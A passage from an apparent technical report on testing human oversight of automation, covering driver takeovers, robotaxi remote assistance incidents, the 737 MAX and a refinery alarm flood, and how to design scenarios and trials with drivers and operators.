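There is also evidence that drivers often intervene successfully. Everyone in the TU Delft experiment avoided a crash, although they were expecting the takeover request and had 7 seconds to respond. In the ADAS-TO recordings, Wang and Zhou estimate that 75.5% of the closing conflicts resolved within five seconds of disengagement. They counted a conflict as resolved when the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or when the time to collision returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. The estimate assumes that conflicts in which the sensors lost track of the vehicle ahead would have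 ended much like the others.

Some takeovers may have corrected errors that the car had not announced. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing from the recorded sensor data, late to appear in them or inconsistent with them, and the drivers still intervened. This is some of the best available evidence that ordinary drivers can detect errors without being asked to take over, though the recordings do not show what the manufacturers' own systems had detected.

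None of these cases proves that the driver prevented a crash, because the assistance might have braked a moment later. Wang and Zhou say their observations cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. An evaluator with access to the driving software could replay each case in simulation without the driver's input and count how many end in a collision. The replays would also identify takeovers that were unnecessary or made the situation worse.

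## Remote assistants, pilots and control-room staff

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but company staff can help it remotely. Pilots and control-room staff also supervise automation, and accident investigators have documented how some of them responded when it went wrong. The operators in the cases below had more than the 2.4 seconds left to the example car's driver, but the extra time did not guarantee a good outcome.

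### How a robotaxi gets help

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistants work. The companies described broadly the same arrangement, in which a person advises the vehicle but does not drive it. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so, as Interiano explains in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (2026). A typical request has four steps.

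1. The vehicle meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a question or a proposed plan. Meanwhile it keeps driving or waits in a safe place.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant.
3. The assistant looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The vehicle checks the answer against what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.

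Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 contains the most detailed figures. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad.

These delays cover only transmission. They are medians, so half of the messages take longer, and Waymo did not give a worst case. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, because the assistant has to look at the scene and respond. If that means 5 seconds, the example car would be 11 metres from the obstacle when the answer arrived. Waymo states that remote assistance is not designed to avoid collisions, which it leaves to the vehicle. An extra 100 milliseconds from abroad therefore matters little for advice, although it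 could matter a lot to someone steering a car remotely.

Average response times can also hide queues. Suppose a power cut disables a city's traffic lights and 300 vehicles ask for help at once. If all 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last vehicles wait 100 seconds. Waymo says its vehicles resolve most requests before an assistant answers, which would shorten the queue. But vehicles stuck at similar junctions may all need help, so a trial should include a surge of requests as well as single ones.

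Waymo's assistants do not watch the vehicles between requests, so they cannot catch a mistake that the vehicle has not detected. Their work can therefore support claims about handover but not about error detection.

Remote help is better suited to the minutes after an event. According to the NTSB, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked and hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The vehicle stopped by itself almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan acted only after the vehicle had stopped, calling the emergency services and later directing the vehicle to the kerb.

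### What seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on the companies' letters and their later correspondence with the senator's staff. The table combines the report's delay figures with the companies' own descriptions of what their assistants can do.

| Company | One-way delay | What the remote person can do |
|---|---|---|
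| Aurora | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Approve a plan or suggest a path |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Not given | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Advise, and move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h) |
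| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Advise |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's assistants can start driving only when the vehicle is stationary, and Tesla describes remote driving as a way to move a stranded vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. The differences between the companies therefore show that each has had to choose its own limit, not that some of them are unsafe.

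None of the seven companies disclosed how often people intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because the vehicle resolves most of them on its own. May Mobility said the figures could mislead because companies do not measure interventions in a standard way. Motional reported that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These are shares of a total that could itself have risen or fallen over the same period.

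Waymo's argument is a good reason to count only the requests that a person answered, but it does not justify withholding that count. Markey's office wants the number because frequent help would weaken the companies' claims about autonomy. Someone assessing oversight needs it for another reason, which is to work out how often wrong advice affects a vehicle on the road. If assistants give *r* answers per mile, a share *e* of the answers is wrong, and the vehicle rejects a share *q* of the wrong ones, the number of wrong answers it acts on per mile is

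*r* × *e* × (1 − *q*).

Waymo's vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week. If assistants answered one request per 100 miles, they would give 40,000 answers a week. If 0.5% of those answers were wrong, there would be 200 wrong answers, and if the vehicles rejected 90% of them, they would act on the other 20. All three rates are invented because the companies have not published the real ones.

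Waymo measures its remote assistants' correctness and handling time. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme against an industry best-practice guide. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. This is useful evidence about procedures, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate or figure for how often its vehicles reject bad advice.

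### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office disputes this, citing an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.
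2. An empty Waymo vehicle approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
5. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

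The NTSB has not reported what the assistant saw or how long the answer took. The picture may have been poor, something may have blocked the view, or the assistant may have misread a clear picture. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame. A slow connection seems unlikely because the bus was apparently signalling throughout, so a picture that was a second old would probably have shown the same thing. The lack of a licence also seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan.

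The incident disproves the claim that a vehicle will always ignore dangerous advice, but it does not show how often vehicles follow such advice. It also suggests that the protection is weakest when the assistant answers a factual question instead of suggesting a path. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to cross, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and wait, which Waymo says one of its vehicles did. In Austin, the vehicle had presumably asked because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little with which to check the assistant's answer.

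The human answer may also have made the outcome worse, because the vehicle had already stopped correctly. The wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly. A company could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a vehicle pass a possible school bus. It could also test the claim directly by giving vehicles deliberately wrong answers in simulation. The results should distinguish wrong paths from wrong facts, since a vehicle that rejects every unsafe path may still accept a false statement.

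Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Waymo had already recalled its software over similar violations, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators later began examining whether the fix was adequate.

### What Boeing simulated for the 737 MAX

Unlike the assistant in Austin, who had one question to answer, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to interpret several warnings at once, a situation that Boeing had not tested. MCAS, the flight-control software involved, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the case is still relevant to learned policies because Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct the software's mistakes.

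MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again 5 seconds later.

In 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* set out four assumptions that Boeing had made, based on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

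- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it with normal control movements, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

These assumptions affected the design of the aircraft as well as the pilots' training. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determined which safety requirements the systems supporting MCAS had to meet. A carmaker could make the same mistake if it assumed that the driver would brake, so rated a missed obstacle as less serious and accepted a less reliable sensor.

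Boeing checked the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the tail at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have, without simulating the reason for the movement. On the real flights, a faulty sensor caused the movement and also set off other warnings.

| What the pilots experienced | Boeing's simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
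| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In about the last six minutes, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every input, but did not fully counter the last few.

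The FAA then expanded the emergency procedure, telling pilots to turn off the powered adjustment of the tail with two cutout switches and leave it off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its flight data suggest that the crew used the switches after the second automatic input. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the tail. The aircraft was still badly out of balance, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the electric system was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more 5 seconds after the pilots last used their electric control.

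Another Lion Air crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the first crash. After several nose-down inputs, the captain turned the system off with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights, and that none of the crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The NTSB said when it released the report that it had not analysed the accident crews' actions, so its findings do not establish how much the missing alerts contributed to the crashes. But they do show that the simulator test could not support the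 assumption Boeing used it for.

The test was flawed because it began with the symptom instead of the fault. An evaluator could make the same mistake with the example car by switching off the brakes' automatic response and timing the driver. If the real cause is dirt on a radar, the driver may also hear a collision warning, see a message that cruise control is unavailable and feel the steering assistance switch off. The evaluator should simulate the dirty radar and let every resulting alert appear, because the driver has to sort through them within the same 2.4 seconds.

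The NTSB recommended that where manufacturers have assumed pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure, they consider all the alerts the failure could produce. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and standards for displays that show pilots which action matters most. In 2002, 16 years before the first crash, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

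### An alarm flood in a refinery

Control-room staff usually have longer to respond than pilots, but they may have to handle hundreds of alarms. On 20 September 2022, two workers died in a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after nearly 12 hours in which alarms had arrived faster than the control room could handle them. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board gives this timeline in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The refinery used conventional control software, not a learned policy.

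| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 p.m. | A control-room operator opens a valve to relieve one overfull vessel, and flammable naphtha begins to fill other equipment |
| 6:10 p.m. | A high-level alarm sounds for a drum that normally holds gas |
| 6:17 p.m. | After a second, more serious alarm, an operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum |
| 6:30 p.m. | An alarm for high flow into the drum sounds 22 times in one minute |
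| 6:46 p.m. | Naphtha that the outside workers have drained to the ground ignites |
| 7:04 p.m. | The valve closes |

The fire started 36 minutes after the first alarm for the drum. Closing the valve early enough could have prevented the fire or made it less severe. The alarm at 6:30 was a clue to where the liquid was coming from, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

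The control desk received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of about one every 12 seconds. Under industry guidance, more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is a flood, meaning more than one operator can handle. During the evening shift, before the fire, the desk received between 24 and 281 alarms every 10 minutes. In the minutes between the drum's first alarm and the radio call, 55 alarms arrived. The drum's alarm had a high priority and its own colour but still did not get a prompt response.

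Many of the alarms were repeats. From 5:30 to 6:45 p.m., the desk received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced 47% of the alarms. If each of the six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every 10 minutes. That is still more than five times the limit, so suppressing the worst repeats would have reduced the flood but not ended it.

The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by causing delays and errors, but it was not the only cause. Draining vessels by hand was a routine task, and a radio call to the outside workers normally solved the problem. The liquid in this drum had usually been a nonflammable mixture. The refinery had no written procedure for a high level in the drum, and it had not effectively told its operators about a similar overflow of naphtha in 2019. The outside workers therefore drained the drum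 as usual, although the liquid was now flammable. This released the fuel for the fire, so it would be misleading to count their intervention simply as a response to an alarm.

Long averages can hide this kind of overload. ISA 18.2, a widely used alarm standard, recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. In a 30-day month, 1% is 7.2 hours, so a control room could meet the target even if one operator spent almost an entire shift in flood. The CSB recommended adding targets for individual floods, including their number, length and peak rate. According to a later CSB update, the refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each case in which a desk receives more than a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

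The refinery also changed the task. The drum now drains automatically to a safer place, and a mechanical barrier blocks the route to the sewer during normal operation. The old alarm indicated only that the level was high. A new one compares two level gauges, only one of which is affected by the liquid's density. If their readings disagree, it warns operators that the liquid probably contains fuel, which they need to know before they act.

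Trials of AI tools for control rooms should reproduce this kind of load. The GridOptions test at TenneT does not show whether operators would notice a poor recommendation while an alarm sounded every few seconds. An AI tool could reduce the load by grouping alarms with a common cause, but it could also increase it by adding its own alerts. A trial should therefore compare operators' responses with and without the tool during the same alarm flood.

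### Comparing the three jobs

The table compares the three settings, using the cases above.

| | Robotaxi assistant | 737 MAX pilots | Refinery control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often open-ended, because the vehicle can wait | Minutes, with 5 seconds between some inputs | 36 minutes from the drum's first alarm to the fire |
| Information | The vehicle's question and its cameras | Conflicting instruments and several alerts | Hundreds of alarms, one pointing to the source |
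| Workload | One short request at a time | Flying by hand while diagnosing the fault | 24 to 281 alarms per 10 minutes |
| Power to act | Advice that the vehicle may reject | Direct control, but switching off MCAS also disabled electric trim | Direct control of the valve, and colleagues outside |

In both the Waymo and refinery cases, people had more time but still misjudged the situation or did not find its cause. The Waymo vehicle was stationary, and the refinery's operators had over half an hour. A manufacturer that replaces its drivers with remote assistants may therefore solve the timing problem but still have to show that the assistants' answers are right.

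An operator's power to act can also both help and harm. The robotaxi assistant has little direct power, which limits the harm from a bad path suggestion but did not protect against a false answer. The refinery workers could open the drain themselves, which let them deal with ordinary overflows quickly but also made the fatal release possible. The Ethiopian crew could switch off the automation, but doing so left them without electric trim when they needed it. An override should therefore be tested to see what the operator can still do after using it.

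These cases cannot show how often people succeed, because investigators mainly study accidents. Thousands of correct answers to robotaxis, or well-handled control-room alarms, may leave no public record. The successes that investigators did record came when the operator could keep the system stable and had time to check. The Lion Air captain who landed safely used the cutout switches as a test. When he turned the system back on and the fault returned, he knew the cause and could leave the system off. The assistant in Santa Monica had a stationary vehicle and a clear task. A remote assistant who is unsure about a school bus could have similar conditions if the company lets the vehicle wait until someone has checked the answer.

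## Choosing scenarios and running the trial

The example car will meet far more situations than a trial can include, and a badly chosen scenario can mislead, as Boeing's simulator test did. Evaluators therefore have to choose scenarios carefully and run them in a way that shows what the driver contributes.

### From a sentence to one exact test case

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words so safety experts can discuss it. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so others can repeat the test. The obstacle example might be written at each level as follows.

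| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, the car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane and the policy does not brake |
| Logical | Speed 80–130 km/h; obstacle detectable from 100–250 m; braking limit 4–6 m/s²; left lane free or occupied; driver watching the road or using a phone |
| Concrete | Speed 100 km/h; obstacle detectable from 150 m; braking limit 6 m/s²; left lane occupied; driver using a phone; alarm after 0.5 s |

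ISO 34501 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a vocabulary for test scenarios, also includes an abstract level between the functional and logical levels. FAME's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, defines an abstract scenario as a formalised description derived from the functional scenario. Such a description might state exactly when a vehicle counts as "in its lane" without giving any speeds or distances.

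Menzel and colleagues point to methods for choosing exact values from the ranges, such as testing the edges of each range and grouping values that should produce the same result. They warn that these methods do not establish how much testing is needed for meaningful coverage.

Coverage is even harder to achieve in trials with people. Three speeds, four distances, two braking limits, two states of the left lane and two driver activities give 96 concrete scenarios. A computer can run the policy through all of them quickly, but if each driver can be surprised only once, testing 20 drivers in each scenario would take 1,920 people.

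The time budget helps narrow the choice of scenarios. At 130 km/h on a dry road, a car that detects the obstacle at 100 metres cannot stop even if the driver brakes at once, so there is no point in testing the driver's braking in that scenario. At 80 km/h and 250 metres, the driver has 9.4 seconds, which is enough for almost anyone who is paying attention. Most of the human trials should fall between these extremes, with a few easy cases to identify drivers who are not watching at all.

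### Where scenarios come from

Engineers can derive scenarios from a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and under what conditions. The list is biased because it includes only what they can imagine. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) distinguishes an analysis that starts from traffic situations from one that starts from the system. The analysis of traffic situations does not cover the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning classifier, so it can be reused for other cars. A learned policy also needs the analysis of the system, because its errors can be peculiar to it. For example, neither car in the track tests described earlier recognised an overturned vehicle.

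Crash and field records describe real events, but they leave out hazards that people dealt with in time. If staff at a site know that a junction is dangerous and send someone to direct traffic, no crash enters the records. A driverless vehicle that cannot follow that person's hand signals may still be in danger there.

Experts who know a place can fill some of these gaps. However, they tend to remember striking events better than routine ones, and their answers depend on what the interviewer asks.

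Software can also search for failures by varying a scenario in simulation and keeping the versions in which the policy does badly. Zheng and colleagues propose using large general-purpose AI models to help generate scenarios, with independent checks on the output. An automated search can find combinations no engineer would think of, but some of the failures it finds may be due to flaws in the simulator. It also looks for cases that are hard for the policy, but these may be easy for a person. A search that looks only for policy failures will never produce a false alarm, because a false alarm occurs when the monitor flags a correct decision by the policy.

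### A catalogue of scenarios for remote operators

In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) collected scenarios from experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, the site of a project to run a driverless shuttle bus. They interviewed 13 people from traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling, in two sessions of about an hour. The participants described difficult situations, wrote them on notes and placed the notes on a map of the route.

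The result was a catalogue of 105 functional scenarios. In one, a stag jumps a fence and runs onto the road. In another, a forklift drives towards the shuttle on the wrong side. In a third, the centre suspends all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. Crash records probably wouldn't include the third, and the researchers considered instructions from local controllers a new category of disturbance. Other operators could copy this method cheaply.

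The study is also limited because no remote operator took part. Medojevic and colleagues rated each scenario's complexity by whether it challenged the vehicle's perception, manoeuvring or decision-making. They found 18 scenarios with one of these challenges, 59 with two and 28 with all three. (Their text gives 14 for the first group, but only the 18 in their table produces a total of 105.) The ratings describe difficulty for the vehicle, not for a remote operator, who might easily follow an instruction to suspend the service yet fail to spot the stag on a video screen. The researchers point out that an operator may also be unable to manage a scenario that the vehicle cannot handle.

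The experts had also just heard a presentation about known problems with automated vehicles, which may have influenced what they remembered. The catalogue is a good source of test situations, but someone still has to add speeds, distances and network delays, and then run trials with operators.

### What ISO 34502 and ISO 21448 cover

ISO 34502 sets out a process for evaluating automated driving systems.

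1. Set the safety objectives that the tests have to demonstrate.
2. Define the relevant range of scenarios.
3. Identify factors that increase risk, and derive critical scenarios from them.
4. Derive test scenarios that cover the range.
5. Turn these into concrete scenarios and assign each one to a suitable test platform.
6. Run the tests and evaluate the results.

An objective can be a limit on how often unsafe behaviour occurs, or a comparison, such as that the system prevents any accident a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. This driver is a model for judging the car, not a participant in the trial.

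The standard applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and the human-machine interface. It defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs "unless prevented by an entity other than the ADS" (the automated driving system), so the missed obstacle is hazardous even if every driver brakes in time. The process can therefore identify situations in which a person must prevent harm, but it does not test whether the person succeeds. Similarly, under ISO 34501 the system under test is the driving system, and a vehicle's performance can represent the system's except in tests that involve interaction with the user.

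ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers much more of the operator's role. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when an algorithm misperceives the road. Its scope includes confusing displays, inattentive users, remote operators and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse.

Direct misuse can cause the system to behave dangerously, as when a driver activates a motorway function in a city. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control, as when a driver falls asleep while responsible for supervising the car. In one of the standard's examples, a car has a camera that monitors the driver, and harm can occur only if the car follows a wrong path, the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. Testing these separately would not show what happens when all three coincide, so a trial should include the combination.

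Under ISO 21448, manufacturers evaluate known hazardous scenarios and the remaining risk from unknown ones. The standard sets no single pass mark for all cars, so a manufacturer might derive an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics, then aim for a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If a person supervised the car during those hours, the result would measure the car and the person together.

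ISO 21448 applies to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must supervise throughout, but ISO 34502 does not. ISO 34502 covers automated driving systems, a term ISO uses only for Level 3 and above, where the system monitors the road itself. The newer ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) explains how to turn scenarios into full test cases with expected results, but it also starts at Level 3.

The 2022 editions of ISO 34502 and ISO 21448 are still current. ISO has approved work on a second edition of ISO 21448, which was only a working draft in ISO's July 2026 entry. The draft's scope still includes foreseeable misuse and remote users.

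### Five types of case

Neither the standards nor the scenario sources guarantee a mix of cases that tests the driver properly. A trial needs at least five types, because each tests a different claim about oversight.

| Type of case | Example | Claim left untested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure with an alarm | The policy misses a parked lorry and the monitor warns the driver | The driver can take over when asked |
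| Real failure without an alarm | The policy and the monitor both miss the lorry | The driver can catch an error that the car has not announced |
| False alarm | The monitor mistakes a road sign for a vehicle | The driver can recognise a needless alarm and leave a correct policy alone |
| Several alarms at once | A dirty radar triggers a collision warning and switches off the steering assistance | The driver can find the urgent problem among the alarms |
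| Long uneventful running | The car drives correctly for an hour or more before anything happens | The driver is still paying attention when needed |

Scenarios in which the system actually fails and an alarm sounds are the easiest to stage, which may be why so many takeover studies use them. However, a trial that uses no other kind of scenario can support only a claim about handover.

*Under pressure* compared announced and silent failures in a simulated automated car and included a drive without any failure. Nobody took over in that drive, so it is reasonable to attribute the other takeovers to the failures. Nine drivers took over after the announced failure and six after the silent one, in which the turn signals stopped working. The difference was not significant, and a broken turn signal is much less urgent than an obstacle. The design is still worth copying, because the drive without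 a failure shows how often drivers take over when nothing has failed.

Long, uneventful drives show whether drivers lose vigilance. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work in which operators who were not controlling a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Automation may also make drivers drowsier, according to *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*. A driver who responds well to a silent failure 5 minutes into a drive may not do so 90 minutes in, so evaluators should stage the same failure at both times.

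### Comparing four groups

To find out what the driver adds, evaluators can run the same scenarios with four setups: the policy alone, the policy with its filter and monitor, that system with a driver, and that system with a driver and explanations. The crash figures below are invented and based on 100 ordinary approaches for every hazardous one.

| Group | Crashes in 1,000 hazardous approaches | Crashes in 100,000 ordinary approaches | Total |
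|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| With filter and monitor | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| With a driver as well | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| With a driver and explanations | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The driver's contribution is the difference between the second and third rows. With a driver, there are 40 fewer crashes in hazardous approaches and 25 more in ordinary ones, for a net reduction of 15. The extra crashes may occur because some drivers brake hard with a lorry close behind. A manufacturer that compared the supervised car with the policy alone would credit the driver with preventing 305 crashes, although the filter and monitor prevented 290 of them.

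Explanations prevent another 30 crashes, 20 of them on the ordinary approaches. In this example, explanations help mainly by stopping drivers from intervening when they shouldn't. A trial with only hazards would not measure most of the benefit.

As with alarms, the result depends on how common hazards are. If the car met 200 ordinary approaches for every hazardous one, crashes on ordinary approaches would double. The total would be 140 crashes without a driver and 150 with one, so the driver would make the car less safe. Evaluators should calculate the total for the roads where the car will drive.

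Even within the hazardous approaches, the reduction of 40 crashes could hide some harm, because the driver might have prevented 45 and caused 5 by overriding a filter that was already braking correctly. Replaying each approach without the driver's input would show whether this happened. Replays can also stand in for the 100,000 ordinary approaches, which nobody could run with real drivers. Evaluators can record needless interventions in a much smaller number of drives, then simulate each one with different traffic behind the car to estimate how often it would end in a crash.

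*Ozone* (2026) describes a small experiment that only compares drivers with and without extra information. Ten drivers went through ten takeover scenarios, such as sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. The system used eye tracking to estimate which hazards a driver had missed, and a display then pointed them out. The researchers kept the background traffic identical with and without the display, which removed one source of chance variation. But they measured success as a share of takeover attempts, so the experiment could not show whether the car would have handled the situation without the driver or how often drivers took over unnecessarily.

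### Surprise and earlier experience

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) closely resembles the obstacle example. On a test track, drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

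In terms of the five links, these drivers had noticed the object but had not understood that they needed to act. A trial that measured only where drivers looked would have counted them as attentive. The experiment revealed the problem because the conflict surprised them after half an hour of good driving. A second obstacle would not have surprised the same people in the same way.

Many simulator studies give up this surprise to collect more data. In the TU Delft experiment, Liang and colleagues gave participants a ten-minute practice drive that included the takeover process, so participants were already familiar with it before the first of the nine recorded takeovers. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), some participants could roughly predict when the takeover would come, and the researchers think reaction times may be longer on real roads.

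*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* notes that researchers need several responses from each person to measure how much those responses vary, but that participants may become highly practised if they keep seeing the same few failures. The study therefore used failures of widely varying severity.

Repetition affects some measures more than others. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled results from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that previous experience of takeovers affects takeover time. But in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, drivers on public roads received four takeover requests in one drive, and their attention to the road did not change significantly, although they looked ahead slightly more before the first request than before the others.

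Experiencing failures can also make drivers more careful. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* found that, among people who repeatedly used a system, those who encountered its limits trusted it less and monitored it better than those who did not. A trial with many failures therefore tests drivers who are more watchful than owners of cars that almost never fail. Evaluators cannot easily correct for this afterwards, because *How Can I Trust You?* found that earlier studies disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more.

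One solution is to let each driver use the car for several uneventful drives on different days and stage a single critical event in the last one. Researchers would choose at random whether that event was an announced failure, a silent failure or a false alarm. The trial would need many more drivers because each would provide only one result, but that result would come from someone who had learned to rely on the car.

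For a private car, the participants should be ordinary buyers who have had the usual introduction to the system, not test drivers who know its weaknesses. A control room may have only a few qualified staff, like the eight operators in the TenneT test, and evaluators can surprise each of them only once. Evaluators could compare several displays with volunteers, then test only the most promising one with the qualified staff.

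### How far to trust a simulator

Silent failures on a motorway are too dangerous to stage with ordinary drivers in traffic, so most of these trials will take place in simulators. *Beyond Basics* explains two ways a simulator can be valid. It has absolute validity if measurements of driving show no statistical difference from those on the road. It has relative validity if a change has the same kind of effect in the simulator as on the road. For example, drunk drivers might swerve by different amounts in the two settings, but still swerve more than sober drivers in both.

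Relative validity is enough to show that drivers respond faster with one display than another, but showing that they can brake within 2.4 seconds requires absolute validity, which is harder to establish. Among 44 studies that directly compared simulated and real driving, about half found one kind of validity or the other, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

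*A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* reports that drivers on the road switched between automated and manual control about 30% faster than a matched group in the simulator. These drivers were not in a hurry, so the result does not justify subtracting 30% from emergency times. If the same difference did hold in emergencies, a time of 3 seconds in the simulator would correspond to about 2.1 seconds on the road, and the example car's driver would brake in time after all.

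Participants in a simulator react faster because they expect something to happen, and they may be bolder or less careful because they know a crash cannot hurt them. It is therefore also unsafe to assume that simulators always make drivers look slow.

Some simulators also remove information that a driver would have on the road. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes a method for adding drivers to misuse tests, using a steering wheel and pedals connected to simulation software. The researchers note that their simulator does not move, so drivers cannot feel the car's motion. A driver in the example car might notice a silent failure by feeling that the car has not begun to slow down. A stationary simulator would remove that cue, so the trial could underestimate how many drivers catch the error. The method also has drivers take over by pressing a button,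 which does not show that they can then avoid the obstacle.

Evaluators can check a simulator by running a few of the same scenarios on a test track with a soft dummy obstacle. If the track produces the same ranking of displays but different braking times, they can use the simulator to choose a display and the track to judge whether drivers have enough time.

### Fixing the measures in advance

People who watch the same run can disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the researchers called this a failure and one called it a success. They recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand and having someone other than the criteria's author apply them.

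For the example car, success might mean that the car stops before the obstacle, stays in its lane and does not cause a vehicle behind to hit it. The evaluators would also have to decide in advance how to count a driver who swerves safely onto the hard shoulder, or one who takes over before the failure begins. If they decided afterwards, they could unconsciously favour the result they wanted. Where possible, the person scoring the recordings should also not know which display the driver had.

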